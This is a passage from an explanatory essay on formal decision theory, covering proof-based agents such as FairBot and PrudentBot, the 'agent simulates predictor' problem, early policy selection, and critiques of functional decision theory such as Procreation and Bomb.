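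Other dependencies don't look like simulation. A twin's probability of cooperating may rise with the agent's without matching it. Cooper and colleagues show that if the twin's probability is a differentiable function of the agent's, they can assign the agent beliefs about where the agent might be, and about how the agent's choice affects the twin's, that make CDT accept the best ex ante policy. In their sense, CDT accepts a policy if the policy is ratifiable.

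CDT may also accept other policies, some of them terrible. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who is woken twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora cooperates on each waking with probability 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³. Dorothea can think of Theodora as running three simulations of her on each waking and usually doing what most of them do. That makes six simulated Dorotheas for each real one, so she gives herself a 6/7 chance of being simulated.

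| Dorothea's chance of cooperating | Her expected payoff | Does CDT accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.08 | Yes |
| About 36% | 1.68 | Yes |
| About 88% | 2.19 | Yes |
| 100% | 2.08 | No |

The 88% policy is the best available, and the 36% policy is the worst. CDT permits the worst policy because Dorothea is indifferent between her two acts if she expects to follow it. So Cooper and colleagues have shown only that CDT permits the best policy.

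The method also fails in some cases where the other party's behavior can change abruptly, as it would if a predictor emptied the box whenever it expected any randomizing at all. In these cases, CDT rejects the best policy under every reasonable set of beliefs about location. Beliefs are reasonable if the agent gives some credence to being each exact copy of herself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that can't arise.

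### An agent that searches for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that works directly on programs. The agent has the source code of the world and of itself, a list of possible outcomes from best to worst, and a list of policies. (A program can contain a full description of its own code through a technique called quining.) The agent looks for proofs of statements of the form "if my output is this policy, the world returns this outcome", and adopts the policy in the first proof it finds. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is strong enough to express claims about what programs do.

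Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the search with blackmail. In Newcomb's problem, it would run as follows.

1. Is there a proof that one-boxing returns $1,001,000? No, because if the agent's output is "one-box", the program returns $1,000,000.
2. Is there a proof that two-boxing returns $1,001,000? No, because if the output is "two-box", the first call leaves the box empty and the program returns $1,000.
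3. Is there a proof that one-boxing returns $1,000,000? Yes. It consists of putting "one-box" in place of both calls and following the program to the end. The agent stops searching and takes one box.

The agent doesn't need to be told that the predictor is running a copy of it. If the copy is written in another programming language, the agent only has to find a proof that the two programs give the same output. This replaces the hardest step in drawing FDT's graph. The world program can also account for a known error rate by returning average winnings. Soares and Fallenstein still count chance as a weakness of the method, because the agent learns nothing about a policy unless it can prove what would follow from it.

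A more serious problem is that anything follows from a false premise, as in the puzzle about the digit of pi. If the agent could prove that it won't two-box, it could also prove that if it two-boxes, it gets $1,001,000. It would then two-box at step 2, contradicting the first proof. So if Peano Arithmetic proves only truths, no such proof exists, and the search is safe from this problem. By the same reasoning, no proof can exist that the agent will one-box, even though it does.

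The search is unreliable for evaluating simpler programs. For example, one can easily prove that a program that always outputs "one-box" doesn't output "two-box", so the search finds an empty proof at step 2 and reports that two-boxing would have been the best choice. For this reason, Soares and Fallenstein doubt that logical implication is the right way to express what would happen if an algorithm had a different output.

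They also admit that the agent could never run. Moving from step 1 to step 2 requires knowing that no proof of any length exists, and no ordinary computer can always determine that. They offer the search as a definition of a good choice, but the definition can fail when others are looking for proofs about the agent. If a predictor fills the box only when she can prove in Peano Arithmetic that the agent will one-box, the box stays empty because no such proof exists.

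### Programs that cooperate by proof

Predictors that rely on proofs can still reward the right kind of agent. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study programs that play a single prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's source code. They describe this game as analogous to Newcomb's problem.

Earlier writers had proposed a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. It can't be exploited, but two such programs that differ in a trivial detail will defect against each other. Simulating the opponent doesn't work either, because two programs that do this will simulate each other forever.

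The program that Barasz and colleagues call FairBot cooperates if it can prove in Peano Arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit it as long as Peano Arithmetic proves only true statements. When two FairBots play each other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, the latter because each program could fail to find a proof if the other fails too.

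A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the matter. It concerns sentences for which Peano Arithmetic proves "if this sentence is provable, it is true". One might expect it to prove this about every sentence. Löb showed that it does so only for sentences it can already prove outright. (According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where the sentence is a contradiction.)

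Let S be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". Anyone who reads their code can see that if S is provable, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, and so both will cooperate. Peano Arithmetic can prove this too, so by Löb's theorem it proves S. The argument behind the theorem goes like this:

1. Construct a sentence T that is equivalent to "if T is provable, then S is true". The technique is similar to quining.
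2. Suppose T is provable. A proof can be checked, so it is also provable that T is provable. Together these give a proof of S.
3. If S is provable, S is true, as the FairBots' code shows. So if T is provable, S is true.
4. Step 3 is just what T claims, and Peano Arithmetic can carry out all the reasoning that led to it. So T is provable.
5. It follows that S is true, and Peano Arithmetic can prove it.

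Both programs find the proof and cooperate. Neither has to assume the other will cooperate or recognize it as a copy, and they can use different formal systems if the systems share enough. They cooperate because a FairBot defects by default and cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate. If each program instead defected only on a proof that the other would defect, the same theorem would make them both defect.

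Real programs can't search for proofs forever. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) studies FairBots that consider only proofs up to a certain length. If the limit is too short, they defect against each other. The paper proves that they cooperate once the limit is large enough, although one might expect each to search in vain and defect at any limit.

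FairBot's flaw is that it cooperates even with a program that cooperates with everyone. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot looks for this second proof in a stronger system, Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. It needs the axiom because FairBot defects against a constant defector only when it finds no proof that the defector will cooperate, and Peano Arithmetic can't prove that no such proof exists.

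Lewis's translation between the two problems turns these programs into agents and predictors. A FairBot predictor fills the box if she can prove that the agent will one-box. A predictor who always cooperates fills it whatever the agent does, and one who always defects leaves it empty.

| Agent | Predictor fills the box on proof | Predictor always fills it | Predictor never fills it |
|---|---|---|---|
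| Always one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Always two-boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| FairBot | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| PrudentBot | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

PrudentBot does as well as any of the others against all three predictors, and its extra question is necessary. FairBot and PrudentBot are what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents, whose acts depend only on what they can prove about how their opponent treats them and certain simpler programs. Barasz and colleagues show that a modal agent that asks only how its opponent treats it can't both provably cooperate with FairBot and defect against an unconditional cooperator. It can prove that both will cooperate with it, so it can't tell them apart. In Newcomb's problem, proving that the box is full isn't enough to tell the agent whether to leave the $1,000. She also has to ask whether the predictor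 would have filled the box for a two-boxer.

How two modal agents treat each other depends only on the logical formulas that define them, and a computer can work it out. Two of Barasz's team wrote a program to do this and used it to check their results. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes the players exchange source code with perfect reliability, and that the proofs may be far too long to find in practice. They also point out that PrudentBot is not the best program against every opponent. One opponent they describe cooperates only with programs that can be proved to cooperate with a constant defector. A predictor that worked this way would fill the box only for agents who would leave the $1,000 behind even if the box were certain to be empty. PrudentBot would get $1,000 from her, while an agent who always one-boxes would get the million.

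## When the agent can out-compute the predictor

A predictor that relies on short proofs is a program with limited resources, so an agent with a faster computer could run it to the end and read the forecast before choosing. In April 2010, Gary Drescher proposed a case in which this ability makes the agent poorer. LessWrong contributors call the case "agent simulates predictor".

The boxes and prizes are the same as in the opaque Newcomb's problem. The predictor relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power instead of simulating the agent in detail. The agent follows UDT, knows the predictor's code and has time to run all of it.

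1. The agent runs the predictor's code and learns the forecast.
2. The forecast is now a known result, so the agent gives it the same probability, either 0 or 1, whichever act it considers.
3. With the forecast held fixed, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, so the agent takes both.
4. The predictor can't run the agent, but she knows that it follows UDT and will simulate her. She can work through the first three steps in general terms, so she forecasts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty.

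The agent's simulation correctly predicts that the box will be empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A slower UDT agent that couldn't finish the simulation would still treat the prediction as depending on its choice. It would one-box, and a predictor who foresaw this would give it the million.

Drescher distilled the case from scenarios that Wei Dai and others had already discussed. In one of Dai's examples, a human bargains with a UDT agent that can simulate the human perfectly. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise neither gets anything. The human doesn't know how UDT works in detail, but has heard that it predicts people well. The human writes 9, trusting the agent to foresee this. The agent does, and its best response is to write 1. The human gets $9 and the agent gets $1, even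 though only the agent can simulate the other player.

### Knowledge that comes from thinking

An agent following UDT doesn't abandon a good policy because of something it observes, such as a million in a transparent box. In Drescher's case, the agent has the predictor's code from the beginning and can calculate the forecast without observing anything, just as it could calculate a digit of pi. UDT sets no limit on how much the agent may calculate while looking for the best policy, so the agent can learn the forecast before it has chosen one.

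The obvious extension is logical updatelessness, which means judging policies from a state in which one hasn't yet worked out certain mathematical facts. *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* calls this one of the central open problems in decision theory and groups it with problems in which a limited agent has to direct a more powerful one. The early agent can write down what to do if a coin lands heads or tails, but it can't write down a response to every theorem its later self might prove. It has to choose a complicated program and hand over control without fully understanding what the program will do.

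An agent that runs the simulation and then ignores the result must still decide which results to ignore, and that decision is also a calculation. If the agent decides after the simulation, ignoring the forecast seems to mean giving up $1,000. If it decides earlier, it has to judge which results will be harmful without knowing what they are.

### Stronger axioms and stronger oracles

A formal version of the case, based on a model by Vladimir Slepnev, separates computing power, which limits how long a search for proofs can run, from the strength of the axioms, which limits what the search can prove at all. The weaker axioms are Peano Arithmetic. The stronger ones are ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that Peano Arithmetic never proves a falsehood.

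| Agent has | Predictor has | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger axioms | Longer search | Agent one-boxes and gets $1,000,000 |
| Longer search | Stronger axioms | Agent two-boxes and gets $1,000 |

In the first row, the agent can prove that whatever the predictor proves about it is true, and that the predictor's search is long enough to discover what the agent does. The agent therefore knows that the box is full if and only if it one-boxes, so it leaves the $1,000 behind.

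In the second row, the agent can run the predictor's whole search, but it can't prove from its axioms that her conclusions are reliable. If the box is full, the agent finds a proof that two-boxing returns $1,001,000, so it two-boxes. If the box is empty, it finds a proof that two-boxing returns $1,000 and no proof that one-boxing returns more, so it still two-boxes. The predictor can prove that the agent two-boxes in either case, so she leaves the box empty.

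This agent has no proof that the predictor is reliable, which might excuse it. But the two can't both be given reason to trust each other. If each system could prove the other consistent, each could also prove itself consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem only an inconsistent system can do that.

Even much greater computing power doesn't help the agent. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, which develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's, replaces the long searches with oracles, imaginary devices that can answer questions no ordinary program can always answer. A halting oracle determines whether any program will ever stop. A second-level oracle does the same for programs that can themselves consult a halting oracle. An agent with a second-level oracle still two-boxes against a predictor who has only a halting oracle but stronger axioms, and the predictor leaves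 the box empty. If they exchange both their oracles and their axioms, the agent one-boxes and the predictor fills the box. The agent does better when it has grounds to trust the predictor, and a stronger oracle doesn't give it those grounds.

### An agent that watches its own clock

In the related limited predictor problem, the predictor simulates the agent for *N* steps and assumes the agent will two-box if the simulation hasn't finished by then. An agent with a halting oracle succeeds if *N* is large enough, because the oracle does the hard computation instantly and the agent's own program finishes quickly.

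An ordinary agent can fail no matter how large *N* is. Suppose *N* is about a trillion and has no description shorter than its 40 binary digits. The predictor's code has to contain *N*, and a proof about what the predictor will do has to quote that code, so the proof is more than 40 binary digits long. An agent that tries every possible proof in order of length will go through more than a trillion candidates before reaching it, and by then the predictor will have stopped watching.

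If *N* is enormous but has a short description, the proof can be short too. One solution for such cases is an agent that reasons about its running time as well as its act. It looks for proofs of the form "if I choose this act and finish within this many steps, I get this much", then chooses that act within that many steps. This works because the agent can decide by a short argument without first simulating the predictor. A commenter on Drescher's case similarly suggested that the agent might prove that relying on any long proof earns only $1,000, and so ignore long proofs. Slepnev replied that the formal agents then available had no way to act on such a conclusion.

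### Choosing a policy early

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Abram Demski, 2017) makes the early decision part of the theory. Its agent uses a logical inductor, the method an agent used in XOR blackmail to assign probabilities to unproved claims. The inductor's estimates improve as it runs through numbered stages. An agent with time to reach stage *n* first stops at a much earlier stage, *f*(*n*), and chooses a policy, which is a program that takes the inductor's final estimates as input and outputs an act. The agent then runs the inductor to stage *n* and follows the policy.

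Suppose the predictor can reach stage *g*(*n*), which comes before *n*. If *f*(*n*) is small enough compared with *g*(*n*), she can work out which policy the agent chose and respond to it. When the agent chooses, it doesn't yet know her forecast. It expects that a policy of one-boxing will lead her to fill the box, so it chooses that policy and follows it even after learning the forecast.

The agent may do slightly better by randomizing than by always one-boxing. If the predictor fills the box whenever she gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95%, an agent who one-boxes with probability 96% averages $1,000,040. If she instead puts in an amount proportional to her confidence that the agent will one-box, the agent does best by one-boxing every time.

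The method depends on *f*, and Demski calls the method a "dirty hack" because it gives no guidance on choosing *f*. One of his suggestions is the logarithm of *n*. With base-2 logarithms, an agent able to reach stage one billion would choose its policy at about stage 30, when its estimates may still be far off. His results show only that the agent eventually chooses well as *n* grows. A slower-growing *f* lets the agent stay ignorant of facts that are easier to compute, but the agent also takes longer to reach sensible policies.

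Sometimes the agent has the harmful knowledge too early for any choice of *f* to help. In another of Demski's cases, a creator examines an agent's code and runs it only if the agent will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting to never existing. If it chooses its policy before it can tell whether it exists, it will decide to plant. But if it begins with axioms about itself or with sensory data, it can infer at once that it exists, and it then has no reason to plant the flowers.

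Demski also thinks the method fails in a case called Troll Bridge, whatever *f* is. Staying put is worth 5 to the agent, and crossing the bridge is worth 10. But if the agent crosses only as one of the random experiments it makes to learn about its options, a troll destroys the bridge and crossing is worth 0. If the agent could prove early on that crossing is worth 0, it would cross only as an experiment, and the troll would destroy the bridge, making the claim true. So if the claim is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem, which makes two FairBots cooperate, the agent can prove it. From then on, it avoids a bridge it could have crossed safely. Demski hadn't checked this argument in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it in the comments. If the argument is right, changing how long the agent waits to decide can't fix every error in how it imagines acts it won't perform.

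### Learning which model to trust

Another repair lets the agent learn from repeated rounds. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* first explains what goes wrong for a simpler agent that learns from occasional experiments, like the one that learned to pay in XOR blackmail. A predictor with less computing power than the agent can't foresee these experiments, so what it puts in the box doesn't depend on them. The agent finds that two-boxing always earns more, two-boxes increasingly often, and ends up with $1,000 a round.

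Under asymptotic decision theory, the agent has a list of models of its environment, each a function that takes an agent and returns a payoff. The agent discards any model that returns the wrong payoff when given the agent itself. For each remaining model, it finds the highest payoff that any of several simple agents would earn. It then picks the model where that payoff is highest and imitates the simple agent that earns it.

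In Drescher's problem, the simple agents include one that always one-boxes and one that always two-boxes. Even a slow predictor can learn to forecast both, so the correct model predicts about a million dollars for the first and about a thousand for the second. An agent that comes to rely on this model therefore one-boxes. It gets the right answer by asking what would happen to a more predictable agent, instead of what would happen if it acted differently after making its calculation.

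The method needs feedback on the true payoff after every round, so it gives an agent no guidance in a single encounter with no comparable history. It also needs a finite list of models. Suppose a button gives an electric shock, and the list includes, for every number *k*, a model in which the button starts giving a reward after *k* shocks. Some model always predicts a reward on the next press, so the agent presses forever.

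The theory's original paper also wrongly claimed that the method does at least as well as every simple agent on its list. Suppose you and an opponent each choose between two options, you win if your choices match, and the opponent's probabilities for each option always equal yours. An agent that always chooses the first option wins every time, and so does an agent that always chooses the second. Because these agents do equally well, the paper's method mixes them evenly and wins only half the time. *Improved Writeup* proposes a narrower optimality claim but leaves it unproved. Its agent also refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, so asymptotic decision theory isn't a general form of updatelessness.

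### Does the predictor predict correctly?

One LessWrong commenter objected that the case contradicts itself. We work out what the predictor does by assuming she foresees two-boxing, but we work out what the agent does by assuming the predictor's forecast stays the same whatever the agent chooses. The predictor therefore seems both to predict correctly and not to.

But the events are consistent. The predictor forecasts two-boxing, the agent two-boxes, and the box is empty. The supposition that she could be wrong appears only in the agent's reasoning, when it compares acts while holding her forecast fixed, so the objection is better directed there. CDT makes this supposition by design, but UDT was supposed to avoid it.

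A second version of the objection is that a faster agent can always make the predictor wrong by computing her forecast and doing the opposite, so she can't be reliable about every such agent. That is true, but she only needs to predict this agent correctly, and it gains nothing by defying her.

Others accept that the case is consistent but call it unfair, because the agent's prize depends on how it reaches its decision. The predictor can foresee one-boxing that follows from a short argument, but might miss the same choice at the end of a long calculation. Dai answers that a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real problem, and that this case captures a difficulty in bargaining. His number game supports this, since the human needs only a rough idea of the agent to exploit it. Another reply is to imagine a long series of encounters with a predictor who learns from earlier ones.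 She would eventually learn any regular policy, whatever code produced it, but this doesn't help an agent that meets her once.

### When to stop thinking

In the number game, the UDT agent would have done better if it had decided to write 5 before simulating the human, and the human knew this. But the human or a second UDT agent could also decide early. If both sides commit to 9 because each expects the other to give way, neither gets anything. An agent that thinks longer about its opponent is less likely to make this mistake, but it risks learning of the opponent's commitment and having to accept $1.

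Years after Demski's post, Richard Ngo asked in the comments whether the agent could add a stage, using very early beliefs to decide how to use somewhat later ones, and those to decide how to use the final ones. Martín Soto replied that extra stages give more protection from harmful knowledge but also leave more to an ignorant early self. He thinks no general solution exists, because to know which facts to avoid learning, the agent must either have thought about them already or have been lucky in its initial beliefs. Demski would prefer a method that respects human intuitions about which facts to set aside. He warns that setting aside too much could give control of an AI system to beings we don't think exist, while setting aside too little could make it miss opportunities to cooperate.

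No published repair handles both a single encounter and the choice of when to stop thinking. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page is still a stub, and the newest posts it lists date from about 2018. *Doubts about Updatelessness* questions whether an agent can achieve more than the partial updatelessness that early policy selection provides. Diffractor, a LessWrong contributor, has worked on unpublished results suggesting that updateless policies may not be very hard to compute and can eventually earn good payoffs. Those results assume that an agent's environment contains little information it would be better off not learning, but the forecast in Drescher's problem is such information.

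## Cases built against functional decision theory

The agent in Drescher's problem fails by a standard that FDT's supporters accept, since they want an agent that gets the million. Other critics question that standard, using cases in which FDT recommends exactly what its designers intended and the critics find the result absurd. Schwarz published two such cases in 2018, after refereeing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. William MacAskill added another a year later.

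### Having a child because your father did

In Schwarz's Procreation, a man wonders whether to have a child. He knows that doing so would make his life miserable, but he would much rather live miserably than not exist. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. FDT tells him to have the child, because if it recommended against doing so, his father might not have had him.

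1. He doesn't ask what would happen if he remained childless. He asks what would be true if FDT's output for this choice were "no child".
2. In that case his father would probably have had no child, so he himself would probably not exist.
3. If the output were "have the child", his father would have had him, and he would be alive and miserable.
4. He prefers the second prospect, so he has the child.

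*Defending Functional Decision Theory* (2022), a post by the LessWrong contributor Heighn, supplies numbers. A childless life is worth $1,000,000, a life with children is worth $100,000, and the father's choice matches the son's with probability 0.99. Having the child is then worth 0.99 × $100,000 = $99,000, and not having it is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. A CDT agent takes his own existence for granted, compares $1,000,000 with $100,000, and stays childless. (Heighn says that this leaves him $990,000 better off than the FDT agent, but the figures give $901,000.)

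The obvious objection to FDT's advice in Procreation is that the son already exists. The same objection applies to leaving $1,000 behind when the contents of both of Newcomb's boxes are visible, but there the predictor has studied the agent, who can say that she is rich because she is the sort of person who leaves the money. The father in Procreation never studied his son. He would have made the same choice if his son had grown up to follow CDT, so among the sons of FDT fathers, the happy ones are those who follow CDT. According to Schwarz, the trouble arises because an agent using FDT imagines the theory *in general* giving a different output, which changes the behavior of everyone who follows it, not just his own.

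Some defenders reply that the story is impossible. They argue that the father also needed a reason to have a child, and he had one only if his own father had followed FDT, and so on back to an ancestor who had no such reason. Schwarz answers that in his story the man only has *reason to believe* that his father faced the same choice. That seems to be enough, because FDT works from the agent's beliefs. Every man in the line can have a child because of what he believes about his father, and only the first has to be mistaken.

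Heighn also rewrites the case to count against CDT by making the father a CDT agent. Heighn says FDT sons then stay childless and live happily, while CDT sons almost certainly never exist. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* answers that, for any decision theory, one can invent a case in which following it turns out badly, and that decision theories "are not theories of what's good for you". A simpler answer is that the father in this version follows CDT whichever theory his son follows, so both kinds of son are equally unlikely to exist, and those who do exist make the same choice.

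FDT does better in another version, where the father followed whatever procedure the son follows. An FDT son can then expect $99,000 and a CDT son $10,000. A reader objected that the son already exists. The objection raises the same dispute as Newcomb's problem with visible boxes, except that the son's life replaces the million dollars.

### A demand for one dollar

FDT tells a victim to refuse a blackmailer who would threaten only people she expects to pay, even if she wrongly expected him to pay. Schwarz objects with a case in which the demand is tiny. You have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it came out, and you can keep it secret by paying the blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting how people react, but not infallible. You are certain you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing wouldn't deter anyone. Schwarz thinks you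 should obviously pay. He considers it irrelevant that people who refuse are seldom blackmailed, because "not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

Suppose the blackmailer demands $1, ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and she threatens everyone who would pay. FDT then recommends refusing only if she threatens fewer than one in a million of those who would refuse. A commenter on Schwarz's review complained that he had ignored the fact that FDT recommends paying a blackmailer who makes enough mistakes. Schwarz replied that he needs only some level of reliability at which FDT recommends refusing. He is right, but at that level the blackmailer would threaten his victim only by a very rare mistake.

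Schwarz's deeper objection is that FDT's high value for refusing comes almost entirely from situations in which nobody refuses anything. If FDT's output were "refuse", the blackmailer would probably make no threat, and you would have nothing to refuse. Schwarz infers that FDT can't simply be CDT with an unusual view of what would happen if you refused, because any such view must at least include your refusing. This also threatens Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that they can adapt James Joyce's representation theorem, a proof that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if maximizing expected utility. Joyce's theorem assumes that supposing an act makes the act certain, but in the blackmail case FDT's supposition makes refusing unlikely.

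A defender can say that FDT's output is a plan for what to do if threatened, and that the plan is valuable because it prevents threats. That is a good reason to want the plan, but Schwarz thinks there are other ways to get its benefits. A CDT agent proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to submission is as hard to blackmail as an FDT agent. Heighn compares this to improving a chess program by declaring the opening position a win. The comparison is fair if Schwarz is offering pride as a way to fix CDT, but his main point is that stubborn people can prosper even if FDT is not the right account of rational choice.

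A reader of Schwarz's review devised a case with more ordinary stakes. As Schwarz restates it, Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday. On Friday she asks for $9 back but cannot make him return it. She convinces him that before paying him she worked out what FDT would recommend on Friday, and that the answer, "return the $9", amused her so much that she gave him $20 instead of $10. Fred ends up with $11 if FDT's output is "return it" and $10 if it is "keep it", so FDT recommends returning the $9. The case has nearly the same structure as Newcomb's problem with visible boxes. The reader suspects that people approve of leaving the $1,000 in that problem because taking it on top of a million looks greedy, and few people would think Fred greedy for keeping his wages.

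### A demon who rewards two-boxers

Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* uses a case called Newcomb's Revenge to challenge a defence often given for FDT, that its agents do better over a lifetime, whatever happens in one unlucky case. The boxes look the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the demon has tried to predict what the agent would do *in Newcomb's problem*, and she puts the million in the opaque box only if the agent would take both boxes there. Everyone who faces her takes both boxes, since her prediction was about a different choice. If she and the original predictor are both right 99% of the time, the average winnings are as follows.

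| Choice in Newcomb's problem | Winnings in Newcomb's problem | Winnings in Newcomb's Revenge |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Both boxes | $11,000 | $991,000 |

Schwarz says that without more information about the world, nobody can tell whether an agent is more likely to meet people who reward trustworthiness or demons who punish it. A commenter answers that people often reward those they judge trustworthy, while such demons are rare.

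FDT has its own answer, because the agent's output in Newcomb's problem affects her winnings in both problems. If she expected to meet the second demon at least as often as the first predictor, FDT would recommend two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. But then FDT's advice depends on problems the agent isn't facing. Schwarz's review had already asked whether an agent who supposes that FDT gives a different output in one problem may assume that its outputs in all other problems stay the same. Yudkowsky and Soares don't answer this question.

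### Bomb

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* contains the harshest case. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left holds a live bomb, and he will slowly burn to death if he takes that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated him and put the bomb in Left if and only if she forecast that he would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) predictions. She left a note explaining that she forecast Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and will never face another predictor.

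CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent compares the expected losses from the outputs "Left" and "Right" as they stood before the prediction. Suppose, as Heighn does, that he values his life at $1,000,000. If the output is "Left", there is a bomb only if the predictor erred, so the expected loss is $1,000,000 ÷ 10²⁴, a tiny fraction of a cent. If the output is "Right", he loses $100. FDT therefore recommends Left to anyone who values his life at less than $100 × 10²⁴, even if he can see the bomb and will burn to death.

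FDT's advice in this case depends on the predictor's accuracy. If a life is worth $1,000,000 and she errs 1% of the time, taking Left carries an expected loss of $10,000, so FDT recommends paying. It recommends Left only when her error rate is below 0.01%.

MacAskill draws a general principle from the case, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. An agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each act would bring should choose the act with the highest payoff. FDT violates this principle. Commenters soon pointed out that the principle also forbids paying Parfit's driver, which many people think is rational. That weakens it as a neutral test, but someone who pays the driver out of gratitude can still accept the principle, because gratitude changes the payoffs.

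### Judging the whole policy

Abram Demski defends taking Left in his comments on the post. He argues that of a trillion trillion agents who would take it, about one burns and the rest save $100. He compares the dying agent to a gambler who loses a bet at trillion-trillion-to-one odds and then calls the bet irrational. Another commenter, who worked at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, compares MacAskill to someone who calls the victims of a plane crash fools for boarding.

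The comparisons to a plane passenger and a gambler both leave out that the agent in Bomb sees the bomb while he can still choose the other box. A passenger doesn't know when she boards that the plane will crash, and a gambler can't take back his stake once he has seen the dice. The agent in Bomb is more like a gambler who has lost but could still walk away without paying, which is the position of the agent in counterfactual mugging. Anyone who would pay the mugger therefore has little reason to be embarrassed by Bomb, while those who wouldn't will think that taking the box with the bomb is the same mistake with much worse consequences.

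Demski claims more generally that anyone who states a decision problem should say how agents come to be in it. Bomb's description includes the predictor and her error rate, so he thinks we should judge policies by the probabilities that held before she acted. MacAskill objects that this would make people ignore evidence. Suppose you expected to prefer an avocado sandwich to a hummus one, then tasted both and preferred hummus. Avocado would still look better by your earlier beliefs. Demski answers that the policy that looks best by those beliefs is to eat whichever you turn out to like. This answers the sandwich objection but doesn't help with Bomb, where the policy that looked best beforehand conflicts with the act that looks best now.

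He adds that CDT and EDT agents choosing a procedure for future problems would often choose FDT, whereas FDT agents would choose FDT. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* disputes the claim about FDT agents. It argues that FDT's published formula updates on observations and UDT doesn't, so an FDT agent who foresaw certain games would switch to UDT. A later note on the post grants that this may not apply to the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer. MacAskill prefers to ask separately which disposition has the best effects and which act does. His "global" version of CDT evaluates both, and accepts that the best disposition sometimes produces the wrong act. Parfit said much the same about the man who takes the drug.

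### What the simulation saw

MacAskill doesn't specify what the predictor showed her simulation. If the simulation saw an empty Left box, the agent's response to seeing a bomb didn't influence the prediction, and even FDT recommends paying. If the simulation saw a bomb, the agent can't tell whether he is the simulation. Stuart Armstrong, another commenter, concludes that the agent almost certainly is the simulation and should take Left.

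That inference depends on what the agent already expects to do. Suppose he cares about the real agent's welfare even if he is the simulation. If he is sure he would take Left, he would see a real bomb only after a one-in-10²⁴ error, so he is almost certainly the simulation and should take Left. If he is sure he would take Right, the simulation and the real agent both see a bomb, so he should give each possibility a credence of about one half. Taking Left would then risk a life to save $100, so he takes Right. Both policies are therefore stable under CDT, whereas only one-boxing was stable in the version of Newcomb's problem with visible boxes. If he cares only about himself, he should take Right whatever he expects to do, because nothing he does as a simulation matters to him afterwards.

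*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) removes the ambiguity with a version called Bomb*. The predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing exactly this bomb, and the other box sprays the room with glitter that takes hours to clean up. The agent once made a "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance. He wants to choose the glitter, but he can't betray his earlier self, so he takes the bomb and burns. The story makes his choice psychologically believable without requiring the claim that burning is rational. But the critics were attacking that claim, and an agent who had never made the commitment would not have this reason to burn.

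A newer case avoids the tiny probability in Bomb. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), from the blog Bentham's Bulldog, describes a case in which everyone falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is 99.9% accurate wakes only those who, thirty years later, will painfully cut off a leg for no benefit. FDT recommends cutting unless losing the leg is almost as bad as never waking. Since 999 of every 1,000 people who would cut off a leg wake up and have to do it, defenders can't dismiss the sacrifice as bad luck. But they can reply, as they couldn't for Bomb, that nearly everyone who makes the sacrifice has received what it was for. The case resembles Parfit's hitchhiker, except that the sacrifice is a leg and benefits no one.

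*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) argues, as defenders of FDT usually do, that critics ignore the dependence between agent and predictor stipulated in the cases. But a critic can accept that the prediction depended on the agent's decision procedure and still ask why that matters to someone who can see the bomb.

### A small change in the predictor

MacAskill's other arguments concern the boundaries between cases that FDT treats differently. One, described earlier, is that FDT's advice must switch at some point in a series of processes that gradually become more like a predictor.

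Heighn denies that the series contains a switch, arguing that what matters to FDT is whether two systems compute the same function, not whether an agent is involved. Someone who fills a box after reading the chooser's gene isn't computing what the chooser computes. This answer is clear, but it is in tension with the broad claim about reliable predictors in *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

Other commenters accept the switch and call it harmless, since a traveler also changes hotels at some point if the price of one gradually rises. But the traveler's threshold is a price, which can be measured. FDT's threshold would depend on the extent to which a process computes what the agent computes, and nobody has said how to measure that.

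### Which algorithm is it running?

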